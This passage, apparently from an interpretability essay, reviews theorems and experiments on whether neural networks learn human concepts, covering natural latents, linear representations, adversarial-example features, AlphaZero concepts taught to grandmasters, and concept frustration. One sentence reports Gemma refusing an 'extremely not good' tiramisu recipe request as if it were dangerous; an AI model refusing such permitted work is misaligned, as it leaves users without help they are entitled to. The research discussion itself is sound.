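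But "a function of its hidden units" can mean any function. A ball's size is a function of the mixed units u and v, so the theorem allows the scrambled network as well as the readable one. The theorem also guarantees little about classifiers. If X₁ is a photograph and X₂ is the label "crow", a natural latent has to be something you can work out from the label alone, such as the bird's species but not its age. The theorem is more useful for models that predict one rich part of the world from another.

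Natural latents also don't always exist. Suppose fever and cough tend to occur together, but patients can have either, both or neither. Then there is no exact natural latent between the two symptoms. Alice could use fever as her latent and Bob could use cough, and each would fully account for the connection, but neither would determine the other. A disease might still be an approximate natural latent between two large sets of test results, if each set alone were enough to diagnose it. Alice and Bob would first have to agree on how to divide the results, and the theorem assumes they can.

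### Why larger models might agree

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give three reasons to expect convergence in real networks:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each new task rules some out.
- **Larger models.** If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to reach something close to it.
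- **Simplicity.** Networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger networks may have a stronger tendency to do so.

They expect networks to converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data.

The argument from tasks works for the digit-sum example, where also asking for the product removed every wrong reading. But no number of tasks can rule out a change of coordinates like the one in the ball example. Huh and colleagues describe a representation by how similar it makes each pair of inputs. Switching from size and brightness to u and v leaves these similarities unchanged, so two networks can converge fully by this measure even if only one has a unit for size.

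A preference for simplicity could favour one set of coordinates, but what counts as simple depends on the architecture and the training method, and may not match what people find simple.

### Concepts behind the next word

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to prove that language models learn human concepts from predicting the next token. They assume that hidden, discrete concepts such as topic or tense generate both a passage of text x and the token y that comes next:

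p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

Here c is a complete combination of concept values, such as "royal, female, singular", and the sum runs over all possible combinations. The concepts can influence one another in any way.

Let r(x) be the model's representation of the text in its last layer. The theorem states that, under certain conditions,

r(x) ≈ A [log p(c₁ | x), …, log p(c_ℓ | x)] + b

The list in brackets has one entry for each of the ℓ combinations. A is a matrix that mixes the entries, and b is a constant. The model would thus contain a linear mixture of the concepts' log probabilities, even though nobody had labelled the concepts.

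The derivation goes like this:

1. A language model scores each possible next token as r(x) · w(y), where w(y) is that token's list of weights. The difference between two tokens' scores equals the difference between their log probabilities.
2. By Bayes' rule, log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y) for any combination c. Liu and colleagues average the right-hand side over all the combinations, weighting each by p(c | y).
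3. Subtracting the result for one token from the result for another gives a weighted sum of the terms log p(c | x), plus a constant and a remainder.
4. Enough pairs of tokens give enough equations to solve for r(x).

The theorem has four conditions, of which the first makes the equations solvable and the others are there to make the remainder disappear:

- **Varied tokens.** If r(x) contains n numbers, there must be n + 1 tokens whose weights differ in n independent directions. This is a mild condition, since random starting weights almost always satisfy it.
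- **Near-invertibility.** The text and the next token must almost settle what the concepts are. Let ε be the probability that the most likely combination is wrong. It must be close to 0.
- **Slowly changing posteriors.** Replacing one token with another must barely change the probabilities p(c | y). The total variation distance between them, ½ Σ |p(c | y₁) − p(c | y₀)|, must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
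- **Coverage.** In a given context, replacing one token with another must change log p(c | x, y) by at most a small amount δ, which also has to approach 0.

The theorem also assumes that the model's predictions match the true probabilities, which requires plenty of data, a flexible enough network and successful training.

### How much the conditions give away

The formula is exact in a simple example. Suppose the only concept is whether a review is positive or negative, both are equally common, and the next word is always "great" in positive reviews and "awful" in negative ones. The next word then determines the concept, so p(great | x) = p(positive | x). This is the case ε = 0, which doesn't need the slow-change or coverage conditions.

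Suppose positive reviews continue with "great" 90% of the time and "awful" 10% of the time, and negative reviews do the reverse. The table compares the true log ratio of the two words with the value the formula gives without the remainder.

| Probability that the review is positive | True log(p(great)/p(awful)) | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 2.11 | 3.68 |
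| 99.9% | 2.19 | 5.53 |

The formula gets worse as the context makes the concept clearer, even though ε shrinks. The theorem excludes this example because the two words imply very different probabilities that the review is positive, which violates the slow-change condition.

If the words carry much less information, say 51% and 49% instead of 90% and 10%, the slow-change and coverage conditions come much closer to holding. The true log ratio then never exceeds 0.04. At 99.9% certainty the formula gives 0.14, so the error is small in absolute terms but more than twice the true value.

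By Bayes' rule, the change that the coverage condition limits is the difference between the log ratio of the two tokens' probabilities given the concepts and the same log ratio given the context. If that difference is close to zero for every combination of concepts, the choice between the two tokens hardly depends on the concepts or the context. Liu and colleagues describe coverage as a condition on the relevant combinations, but their proof applies it to every combination that could have produced the second token. The approximate theorem therefore gives weak support for expecting the formula to hold when words do depend on concepts.

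In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) instead assume that all concepts are yes-or-no and that each token reveals the value of every concept. In their example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" implies that the next word is royal but doesn't determine its gender, so it could be "king" or "queen".

They first prove that if the odds of a concept are the same in every context that leaves it open, the differences within matching pairs of tokens, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", are parallel. This holds only within the part of the space that those contexts cover. The odds are the same when concepts are independent, for example, but that would be rare in real language.

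Jiang and colleagues' second result depends on the training method instead. When a context determines a concept's value, the model has to push the probability of the wrong value towards zero. Gradient descent then tends towards the direction that separates the two values by the widest margin, which is the same for every pair. To prove that this inductive bias exists, they simplify the loss and hold the contexts' representations fixed while the tokens' weights change. The proof explains why a model might encode a given concept as a single direction, but not why that concept would be a human one.

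### Tests on language models

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts behind real text, so Liu and colleagues can't test their theorem directly. They began with artificial data generated from three yes-or-no concepts. When they gave the network more observed variables, which revealed more about the concepts, a linear classifier could identify the concepts more accurately from the network's representation. The results were similar with four to eight concepts that influenced one another in randomly chosen ways.

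For real language models, they used word pairs for 27 concepts, such as "accept" and "accepts", "actor" and "actress", or "April" and the French "avril". For each concept they computed two directions in the model's representation:

1. The difference between the representations of the two words in each pair, averaged over the pairs.
2. The direction that a linear classifier uses to tell the two kinds of word apart.

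According to the theorem, the two directions should match for the same concept but not for different ones. This roughly held in models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The researchers repeated the test with half of the pairs for the first direction and the other half for the second, to check that the match didn't come from using the same words twice. They also compared the results with those from classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The pattern was similar for eight more concepts, including truth and toxicity.

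These results are good evidence that the models encode the chosen distinctions linearly, but only weak evidence for the theorem. Any concept that shifts the representation in a consistent direction would pass the test, whatever the reason for the shift. The mismatch between different concepts is also unsurprising, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. Seventeen of the 27 concepts concern word forms such as plurals, endings and capital letters. Since people chose all the concepts, the test can't show whether the models also use distinctions that people don't have.

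Liu and colleagues also tried to check the theorem's conditions. They trained a probe for each concept and rescaled the 27 outputs to add up to 1, to approximate the concepts' probabilities. The theorem requires ε to be close to 0, but their estimate of ε was above 0.75 for 95% of inputs. They report that the distance between posteriors multiplied by |log ε| is small, at most 0.086, but that is partly because their ε is large (|log 0.75| is only 0.29). With the same distance and an ε of 0.01, the product would be about 1.35. Their estimate is crude, and the true ε may be much smaller, but the measurement doesn't show that the conditions hold.

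The theorem also covers only the last layer. Researchers often find linear concepts in the middle layers, and some of these weaken or change form before the output.

### A mixture is not a set of concepts

Even if the formula holds, the concepts may not be human. Liu and colleagues call the hidden variables human-interpretable concepts, but their proof would work for any variables that meet the conditions. For example, people sort royal men, royal women, common men and common women by gender and rank. A machine could sort them by gender and by a second concept that applies only to royal men and common women. Both pairs of concepts give the same four combinations with the same probabilities, so the theorem can't be used to choose between them.

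Liu and colleagues give a separate reason to expect human concepts in language models. People write text using their own simplified picture of the world, so a model that predicts text learns from data that human concepts have already organised. They contrast this with models trained only on images, which learn from much rawer data. This difference makes their assumption more plausible for a language model than for a network that reads X-rays. But text also contains patterns that its writers don't notice, such as small habits of word choice that can identify an author.

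*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues instead that, without labelled concepts, a model has no signal to organise its representation around human categories and uses whatever arrangement minimises the loss. The two sides can agree that the loss drives learning while disagreeing about whether the arrangement that best predicts human text also matches human categories. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) likewise treats predicting correctly and recovering a concept as separate abilities when a model learns from examples in its prompt, and uses supervised training to teach concept recovery.

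The mixture can also lose information. Thirteen yes-or-no concepts have 8,192 combinations, but one of the Llama 2 models in the study has only 4,096 numbers in its last layer. Twenty concepts have more than a million combinations. When there are more combinations than numbers, no linear method could recover all their log probabilities separately. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the linear transformation is invertible, although the conference listing for *I Predict Therefore I Am* describes it as "invertible". The paper's abstract leaves out that word.

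*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reduces this problem. It shows that if the context almost determines the concepts, the representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log probabilities of individual concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts then need 40 numbers instead of a million. However, the proof again assumes that the concepts' probabilities change little from one token to another.

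The mixture still has to be separated into individual concepts. Many different sets of concepts can produce the same representation, especially if there are more concepts than dimensions. The researchers therefore assume that only a few concepts are active in any one context, which is also the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. This can be enough in theory to determine the concepts, but they warn that limited data and imperfect training often break the conditions this requires. Several sparse solutions may then fit equally well, and some may be noise.

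This matters when changing a model's behaviour through its concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that the same change to a concept can produce different changes to the network under two different solutions.

### What else makes recovery possible

Data from different conditions can separate mixed concepts, while predicting more of the same data doesn't. In the ball example, size and brightness are independent and normally distributed. Suppose a researcher adds a second collection in which the balls are one standard deviation larger on average and equally bright. Only size has changed, but the averages of u and v have both risen by about 0.71. A learner that assumes only one concept changed can therefore reject u and v.

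Without that assumption, it can't, because a world in which u and v both changed would produce exactly the same pictures. The second collection helps only because the learner has some information about how it differs from the first.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, put many results of this kind into one framework. It covers data with extra labels, data from several environments, and data from interventions. For each condition a, they compare the distribution of concepts with that in a reference condition a₀:

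log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

For the larger balls, this is s − ½, where s is size. If two models fit the data equally well in every observed condition, some transformation turns one model's concepts into the other's and preserves all of these differences. The concepts are identifiable if the only such transformations that satisfy the model's assumptions are harmless ones, such as reordering. Yi and colleagues also show that the two models will agree in a new condition if and only if the transformation preserves the difference for that condition too.

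Many methods in this field try to recover every factor behind the data, and usually need at least as many environments as factors. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only the concepts that somebody cares about. They treat a simple concept, such as redness, as a direction in an underlying representation. The person building the model starts with a general set of pictures, then collects more sets by filtering for particular values of the chosen concepts, for example by keeping only dark red objects. The filtering can be noisy.

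A method can provably recover n chosen concepts from only n + 2 environments, or sets of data, if the sets vary enough, so ten concepts would need 12. It recovers how strongly each concept is present, but not the concepts' original order or the scale and zero point of their measurements. The function that turns representations into pictures can be very complicated, as long as it is smooth and no two representations give the same picture.

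Ordinary class labels can also help if the classes differ in which concepts they involve. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles involve "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates every pair of these concepts except "predator" and "sleek body", which both belong only to sharks. Separating those two would take another class that involves one without the other.

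Zheng and colleagues prove that, with enough variety among the classes, every class-related concept is identifiable up to reordering and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each concept. Their method looks for the model with the fewest links between classes and concepts. It also assumes that the concepts are independent within each class. This is plausible for some concepts, but not for weight and wing length in birds, since heavier birds of the same species tend to have longer wings.

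Each approach in this table needs extra information or an assumption that accurate prediction doesn't provide.

| Approach | What researchers assume | What they can recover | How it fails in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired examples | The two items differ in only one concept | A direction for that concept | Clean pairs are hard to write, and "Austria" and "Vienna" differ in more than one way |
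| Extra labels, such as classes | Classes involve different concepts, which are independent within a class | Each class-related concept, up to order and rescaling | Concepts that always occur in the same classes stay mixed |
| Several environments | The concepts vary between environments, but the way they produce the data does not | Potentially all the factors | There may be far more factors than environments |
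| Interventions | Each one changes a limited set of concepts | Concepts, up to transformations that fit every observed change | A drug meant to change blood pressure may also change heart rate |
| Sparse dependence | Only a few concepts are active in each case | Individual concepts from a mixture | Several sparse solutions may fit, including noise |
| Aiming only at chosen concepts | Each concept is a direction, and the filtered datasets vary enough | The chosen concepts, up to order, scale and zero point | Somebody has to choose the concepts and collect data for them |

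Trying to recover only chosen concepts requires the least data for each concept, but people have to know what they are looking for. Rajendran and colleagues explain that their method can't determine anything outside the chosen concepts, because the datasets don't vary anything else in a controlled way. If a model predicts well by using a distinction that nobody has thought of, people won't have collected the data needed to find it.

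## The case that machines learn useful concepts people lack

Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, the useful concepts that people don't use probably far outnumber the ones they do. This conflicts with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which implies that models should rarely predict well by using concepts that people lack. Nobody can count such concepts, but experiments with image classifiers and a chess program suggest that some exist.

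### Adversarial examples

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses a well-known adversarial example in which researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. People can't see the difference, but a network labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different architectures and training data, and often produce the same wrong label. This is hard to explain if the networks have memorised accidental noise in their training data, as many researchers first thought, because each network should then have its own weaknesses.

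Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They think the networks use cues that really do predict the label, but people can't see these cues, and a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. To define the cues, let y be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let f(x) be a measurement of the picture x, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

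- A cue is **useful** if E[y · f(x)] is above zero, which means that it goes with the label on average.
- It is **robust** if E[min y · f(x + δ)] is also above zero, where the minimum is over all the small changes δ that an attacker may make.

Suppose that y is 1 for dog pictures and −1 for cat pictures, and that f is 1 when a picture contains a certain faint texture and −1 when it doesn't. If 90% of dog pictures and 10% of cat pictures have the texture, then E[y · f(x)] is 0.8. If an invisible change can always add or remove the texture, the worst-case value is −1. The texture is therefore useful but not robust, whereas nobody can invisibly change the shape of a dog's ears. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor ear shape over texture.

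### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether such cues occur in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the main guide to the labels:

1. They took an ordinary training picture, such as a dog, and chose a different label, such as "cat".
2. They altered the pixels very slightly until a standard network classified the picture as a cat.
3. They added the altered picture to the new training set with the label "cat". To a person it still looks like a dog with the wrong label.
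4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

One version of the experiment used randomly chosen new labels. In the other, every picture of a class got the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled "cats" and all cats "ships". The experiment used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

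| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative because its wrong labels were fixed. A network that learned what dogs look like would call them cats, so the visible cues could only lower its score on normal photographs. The network must have learned about cats from the faint changes to the images, and those patterns must also occur in real pictures of cats.

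With random labels, some visible information may have survived the procedure. Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh, who found that this information could account for a small part of the test accuracy. It can't explain the results with fixed labels, where it would lead the model to wrong answers.

In the reverse experiment, researchers took a network trained to resist adversarial examples and made pictures that kept only the cues it used. They then trained a new network on those pictures in the ordinary way. It was accurate on normal photographs and also much harder to fool, which suggests that vulnerability to adversarial examples comes partly from the data and not only from the training method.

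Shared cues would also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures, and those that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### How far the result goes

Some adversarial examples are just errors. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that don't fool other networks, and found that training on them doesn't produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim that some useful cues are invisible to people and make networks vulnerable, not that every adversarial example depends on such a cue.

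Several research groups published comments on the study in the journal *Distill* in 2019. According to Buckner, even the initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the results. The debate about causes has continued, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation in its title. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. Any rival explanation must still explain how a network can learn to recognise real cats from pictures of dogs labelled "cat".

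The cues may also be less foreign to people than they seem. Buckner describes experiments in which Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images, many of which looked like nonsense, and asked which labels a computer would give them. People did better than chance on most of the images. In another study, slightly altered pictures fooled people who had only a short time to look. These results suggest that human and machine vision overlap even on adversarial images, though neither shows that people can use the cues in the mislabelled pictures.

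Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both faithful to a model and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on such cues. That would follow only if people couldn't learn to understand the cues, which the experiments didn't test. The experiments also changed many cues at once and didn't identify any of them. We know that the cues predict labels, but not whether they amount to concepts or what they correspond to in the world.

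### Real kinds or artefacts

Buckner, a philosopher, connects this problem to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", yet people expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that picks out useful properties such as green. Buckner points out that this is a reason to trust familiar properties but doesn't show that unfamiliar ones are useless. A network that measures similarity differently might find properties that no person would notice but that predict just as well.

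But a pattern can predict something well without being a property of it. Buckner calls such patterns *artefacts*. A lens flare in a photograph contains information about where the light source is, but its shape comes from the lens and matches nothing in the scene. When Buckner lived in Germany, one forest on his cycling route reliably brought on the visual disturbance of a migraine, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. He had these migraines nowhere else in Germany, so the disturbance perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but it wasn't a property of the forest.

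It is a mistake to dismiss a pattern just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, and feathers that look plain and dark to people may look strikingly patterned to them. A biologist who ignored the extra colours would miss something that affects how the birds choose mates.

Buckner suggests several ways to tell the two apart:

- **Find the cause.** Image-generating networks used to produce faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced these to a particular setting in the network and then reduced them.
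- **Use different methods.** If quite different learning methods all find a pattern, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.
- **Intervene.** If changing the pattern changes other things in the way a scientist predicts, it is probably real. Treating Buckner's migraine would not have changed the forest.

The mislabelled pictures do fairly well on the second test, since several architectures learned from patterns that had fooled a different one. But these networks all learned from the same photographs by similar methods, so the patterns could still be artefacts of how people took or processed the pictures. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on a person's purpose. For example, a film director may add a lens flare deliberately, and a detective may use one to work out where a lamp stood.

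Boge (2023) takes a more deflationary view of what networks learn. According to Freiesleben, Boge thinks they form *functional concept proxies*, which function like a concept in some contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts. For example, a network might have a unit that separates pedestrians from everything else in street photographs. A person who has the concept of a pedestrian also knows that pedestrians can be hurt, that they may be going somewhere, and that a cyclist who gets off the bike becomes one. The unit would support none of those inferences, and it might fail on photographs taken from above.

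Boge nevertheless thinks that a network could form a proxy for a scientific concept that people haven't learned and may not be able to learn. Scientists would have a reliable signal, but they would have to work out its meaning themselves. Freiesleben adds that a network may also give a real cue too much weight. Even if the altered panda has a gibbon-like texture, the network should have given more weight to the animal's shape.

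### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a better test, because experts have studied it for centuries and the strength of an idea is easy to measure. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search procedure explores possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that the network's representations correspond closely to many human chess concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

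Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. They collected positions where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move, since these probably depend on something it learned near the end of training. For each position, the search gives a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction v in the network's representation. They looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

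v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ is the representation of the position in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. If two units have the values 2 and 1 in the preferred line and 1 and 3 in the rejected one, then v = (1, 0) works, because it gives a score of 2 against 1. For a concept that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. (As printed, v = 0 would also satisfy the conditions, so the search must exclude it somehow.) Keeping the sum small favours directions that involve few units, and comparing many rejected lines makes it less likely that v mixes several ideas.

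*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In one layer, the directions correctly ordered 99% of new comparisons about which pieces were on the board and 92% of those about strategic themes, but only 76% of those about concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program. AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a strategic theme when the researchers pushed its representation in the direction for that theme. The directions therefore affected play, which is Freiesleben's second test for a represented concept.

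Many of the directions found without labels were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice:

1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in under 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
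2. **Novelty.** They gave AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the representations of AlphaZero's games, however many components they used. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. In the layer Schut and colleagues used most, the representations of AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those of human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. So AlphaZero's games, as the network represents them, contain something that those human games don't, but a grandmaster might still know an idea that rarely comes up in play. They accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, especially when nobody can describe the concept fully in words.

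### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

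| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero would first have used the bishop to attack from a different square, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens the protection around Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, together worth six points against the queen's nine, and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

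Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are old ideas, but Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero combines them in a new way. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, but admit this description may not capture it and it isn't obvious what the example positions have in common. So the grandmaster may have learned to use the concept without being able to explain it. By Freiesleben's definition, it becomes a human concept only once somebody can also communicate about it.

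The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is modest. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But scores change by whole puzzles, and changes with that average and that split imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be above zero in most such samples, but with far less certainty than the reported standard error implies.

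The study also didn't test the grandmasters on concepts they hadn't studied. Schut (2025) acknowledges in a doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, that the players may simply have learned to look for the sort of move a chess program would play. Testing them on unstudied concepts would have shown whether that was enough to explain their results. Schut replies that these players already work with chess programs regularly, and that learning to think more like one would still be useful. That is true, but it would be a different result from learning a specific new concept. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

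### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through examples, so they did not have to describe them. Hewitt and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the chess study, argue that people will eventually need words for such concepts. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share terms such as "fork" and "pin". They could describe a fork in a sentence each time, but the word is shorter and easier to combine with others.

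Researchers can create a word for a language model by adding a new token to its vocabulary and putting it in prompts. They then collect pairs of answers, one better and one worse by the standard the word should express. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the new token, until the model favours the better answers. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

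In two of their three examples, Hewitt and colleagues teach human concepts to Gemma, a language model from Google. In the first, they asked for answers of 400 to 600 words, or of 600 to 1,000, and Gemma's answers to their test prompts were never within the requested range. Its answers were within range much more often when they replaced "ensure" with a new word.

The second word means roughly "different from your earlier answers". In a test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even a hundred tries gave it about a 20% chance. The word made its guesses much more varied.

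Only the third example passes a concept from the machine to people. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, the answer was effusive. When they asked for an "extremely not" good one, Gemma refused, as if the recipe might be dangerous. Its average scores for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. This revealed that Gemma often gives refusals the lowest scores, but people can understand that without a new word.

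A new name doesn't explain a machine concept, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. In the follow-up work on neologism learning, a model gave odd descriptions of its new words. These descriptions were useful for controlling the model but didn't teach people the concepts.

### Noticing that a concept is missing

People have to suspect that a concept exists before they can name it or teach it. To find concepts that people lack, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose in *Concept frustration* looking for places where a machine's concepts conflict with the relations people expect between their own.

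In one thought experiment, a traveller believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. When one rises, the other falls. On a globe with a radius of 1, a traveller on the equator is about 1.57 from each pole, measured along the surface. Walking 0.3 towards the North Pole changes the distances to 1.27 and 1.87. But if the traveller instead descends from the equator to a depth of 0.2 and measures along a smaller sphere at that depth, both distances shrink to about 1.26. The traveller has no concept of depth, so can't explain why both distances fell.

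Parisini and colleagues detect such cases by comparing signs. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to some direction that the machine has learned. The three are *frustrated* if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are both negative, because both distances fall as depth increases, so their product is positive. Z is also negative, because the two distances move in opposite directions, even though one would expect them to move together given their shared relationship with depth.

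This is logically consistent. For example, three shares of a fixed budget can unsurprisingly all be negatively correlated with one another. Frustration therefore hints that a concept may be missing but can't prove it.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. The ordinary method compares two directions in the network's representation and treats all units alike. Parisini and colleagues instead give more weight to changes that affect the prediction, especially when the prediction is uncertain. For example, the ordinary similarity between the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0. But if only the first unit affects the prediction, both directions have the same effect on it, and their weighted similarity is 1.

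In a simulation, models had to predict whether a buried treasure was within a certain distance. They had labels for the distances to the two poles but not for depth. The simulation ran 50 times on a round Earth, where depth changes both distances, and 50 times on a flat one, where it changes neither. Frustration was significantly higher on the round Earth by the task-aware measure (p = 0.0054), but the difference was not significant by the ordinary measure (p = 0.118).

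The second result doesn't prove that the ordinary measure can't detect depth, since a larger simulation might have found a difference. The first result shows a difference across many runs, so a researcher with one model might not be able to tell which Earth it came from. The method also finds only a direction in the representation, which somebody then has to interpret to identify the missing concept.

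Parisini and colleagues also tried it on real data by hiding a concept they already knew. For example, they predicted whether news headlines were sarcastic, first from positive and negative sentiment alone and then with emotional intensity added. In headlines, positive and negative sentiment tend to oppose each other, but both rise with intensity. Adding intensity reduced the frustration between positive and negative sentiment (p = 0.0488). A test with photographs of gulls and terns gave a similar result. In artificial data, concept bottleneck models were less accurate when the hidden concept was of this kind than when it fitted the known ones, while ordinary networks did about equally well in both cases.

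This makes frustration a promising way to check whether a concept set is incomplete. But all the missing concepts in the tests were human ones, so the tests don't show that the method can find a concept nobody has.

### Were the concepts ever out of reach?

The objection to all these successes is that they reveal little about concepts people can't learn. If a grandmaster can learn a concept from a few puzzles, it was already within human reach, and the researchers selected against unlearnable concepts from the start. Schut and colleagues recruited champions because they expected AlphaZero's ideas to lie just beyond what such players already knew. Hewitt and colleagues likewise think a new word will succeed only if its meaning is close to what people already understand.

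The objection is right about how far the evidence extends. The 97.6% of candidates that failed the teachability filter can't be counted as concepts too hard for people, because the student in that test was another version of AlphaZero, and many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar or applied to only one position.

The more modest claim that machines learn some useful concepts before people do could still be true. If the grandmasters did learn something specific from AlphaZero, existing human concepts were not enough to describe how it played, even though people could extend them. A concept that people could learn but haven't yet is still a problem for someone who has to check a model today.

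A successful teaching experiment can't show that a concept is unteachable, and a failed one is ambiguous. The grandmasters got worse on two concepts, but they had only four examples of each and limited time. The cues in the mislabelled pictures seem closer to being beyond people, who look straight at them and don't see them. But people can't see a bird's extra colours either, and they can still measure them with instruments and work out what they do. To make a good case that a concept is beyond people, researchers would have to show that a model uses it and that experts still fail to grasp it after long teaching by several methods. None of these studies tried to do that.

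## Whether machine and human concepts grow alike: the measurements

If good prediction favours human concepts, models should become more like people as they improve. There is good evidence that models resemble each other, at least roughly, and mixed evidence that they resemble people. There is very little evidence about whether models use what they share with people to produce their answers. Researchers test these claims with the same few measures, so support for one is easily mistaken for support for another.

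### How to compare two systems

Two networks may have different numbers of units, and nobody can read out a person's representation directly. Researchers therefore give both systems the same items and compare which items each one treats as similar. They usually do this in one of three ways:

- **Odd-one-out judgements.** A person or model gets three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object sets the context. Tomato and milk may go together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.
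- **Similarity tables.** Researchers list how similar each system finds every pair of items, then measure how well the two lists agree. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) correlates the lists. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is related, but the broadest differences between items dominate its score.
- **Nearest-neighbour overlap.** For each item, researchers find the k most similar items in each system and count what share of them the two systems have in common.

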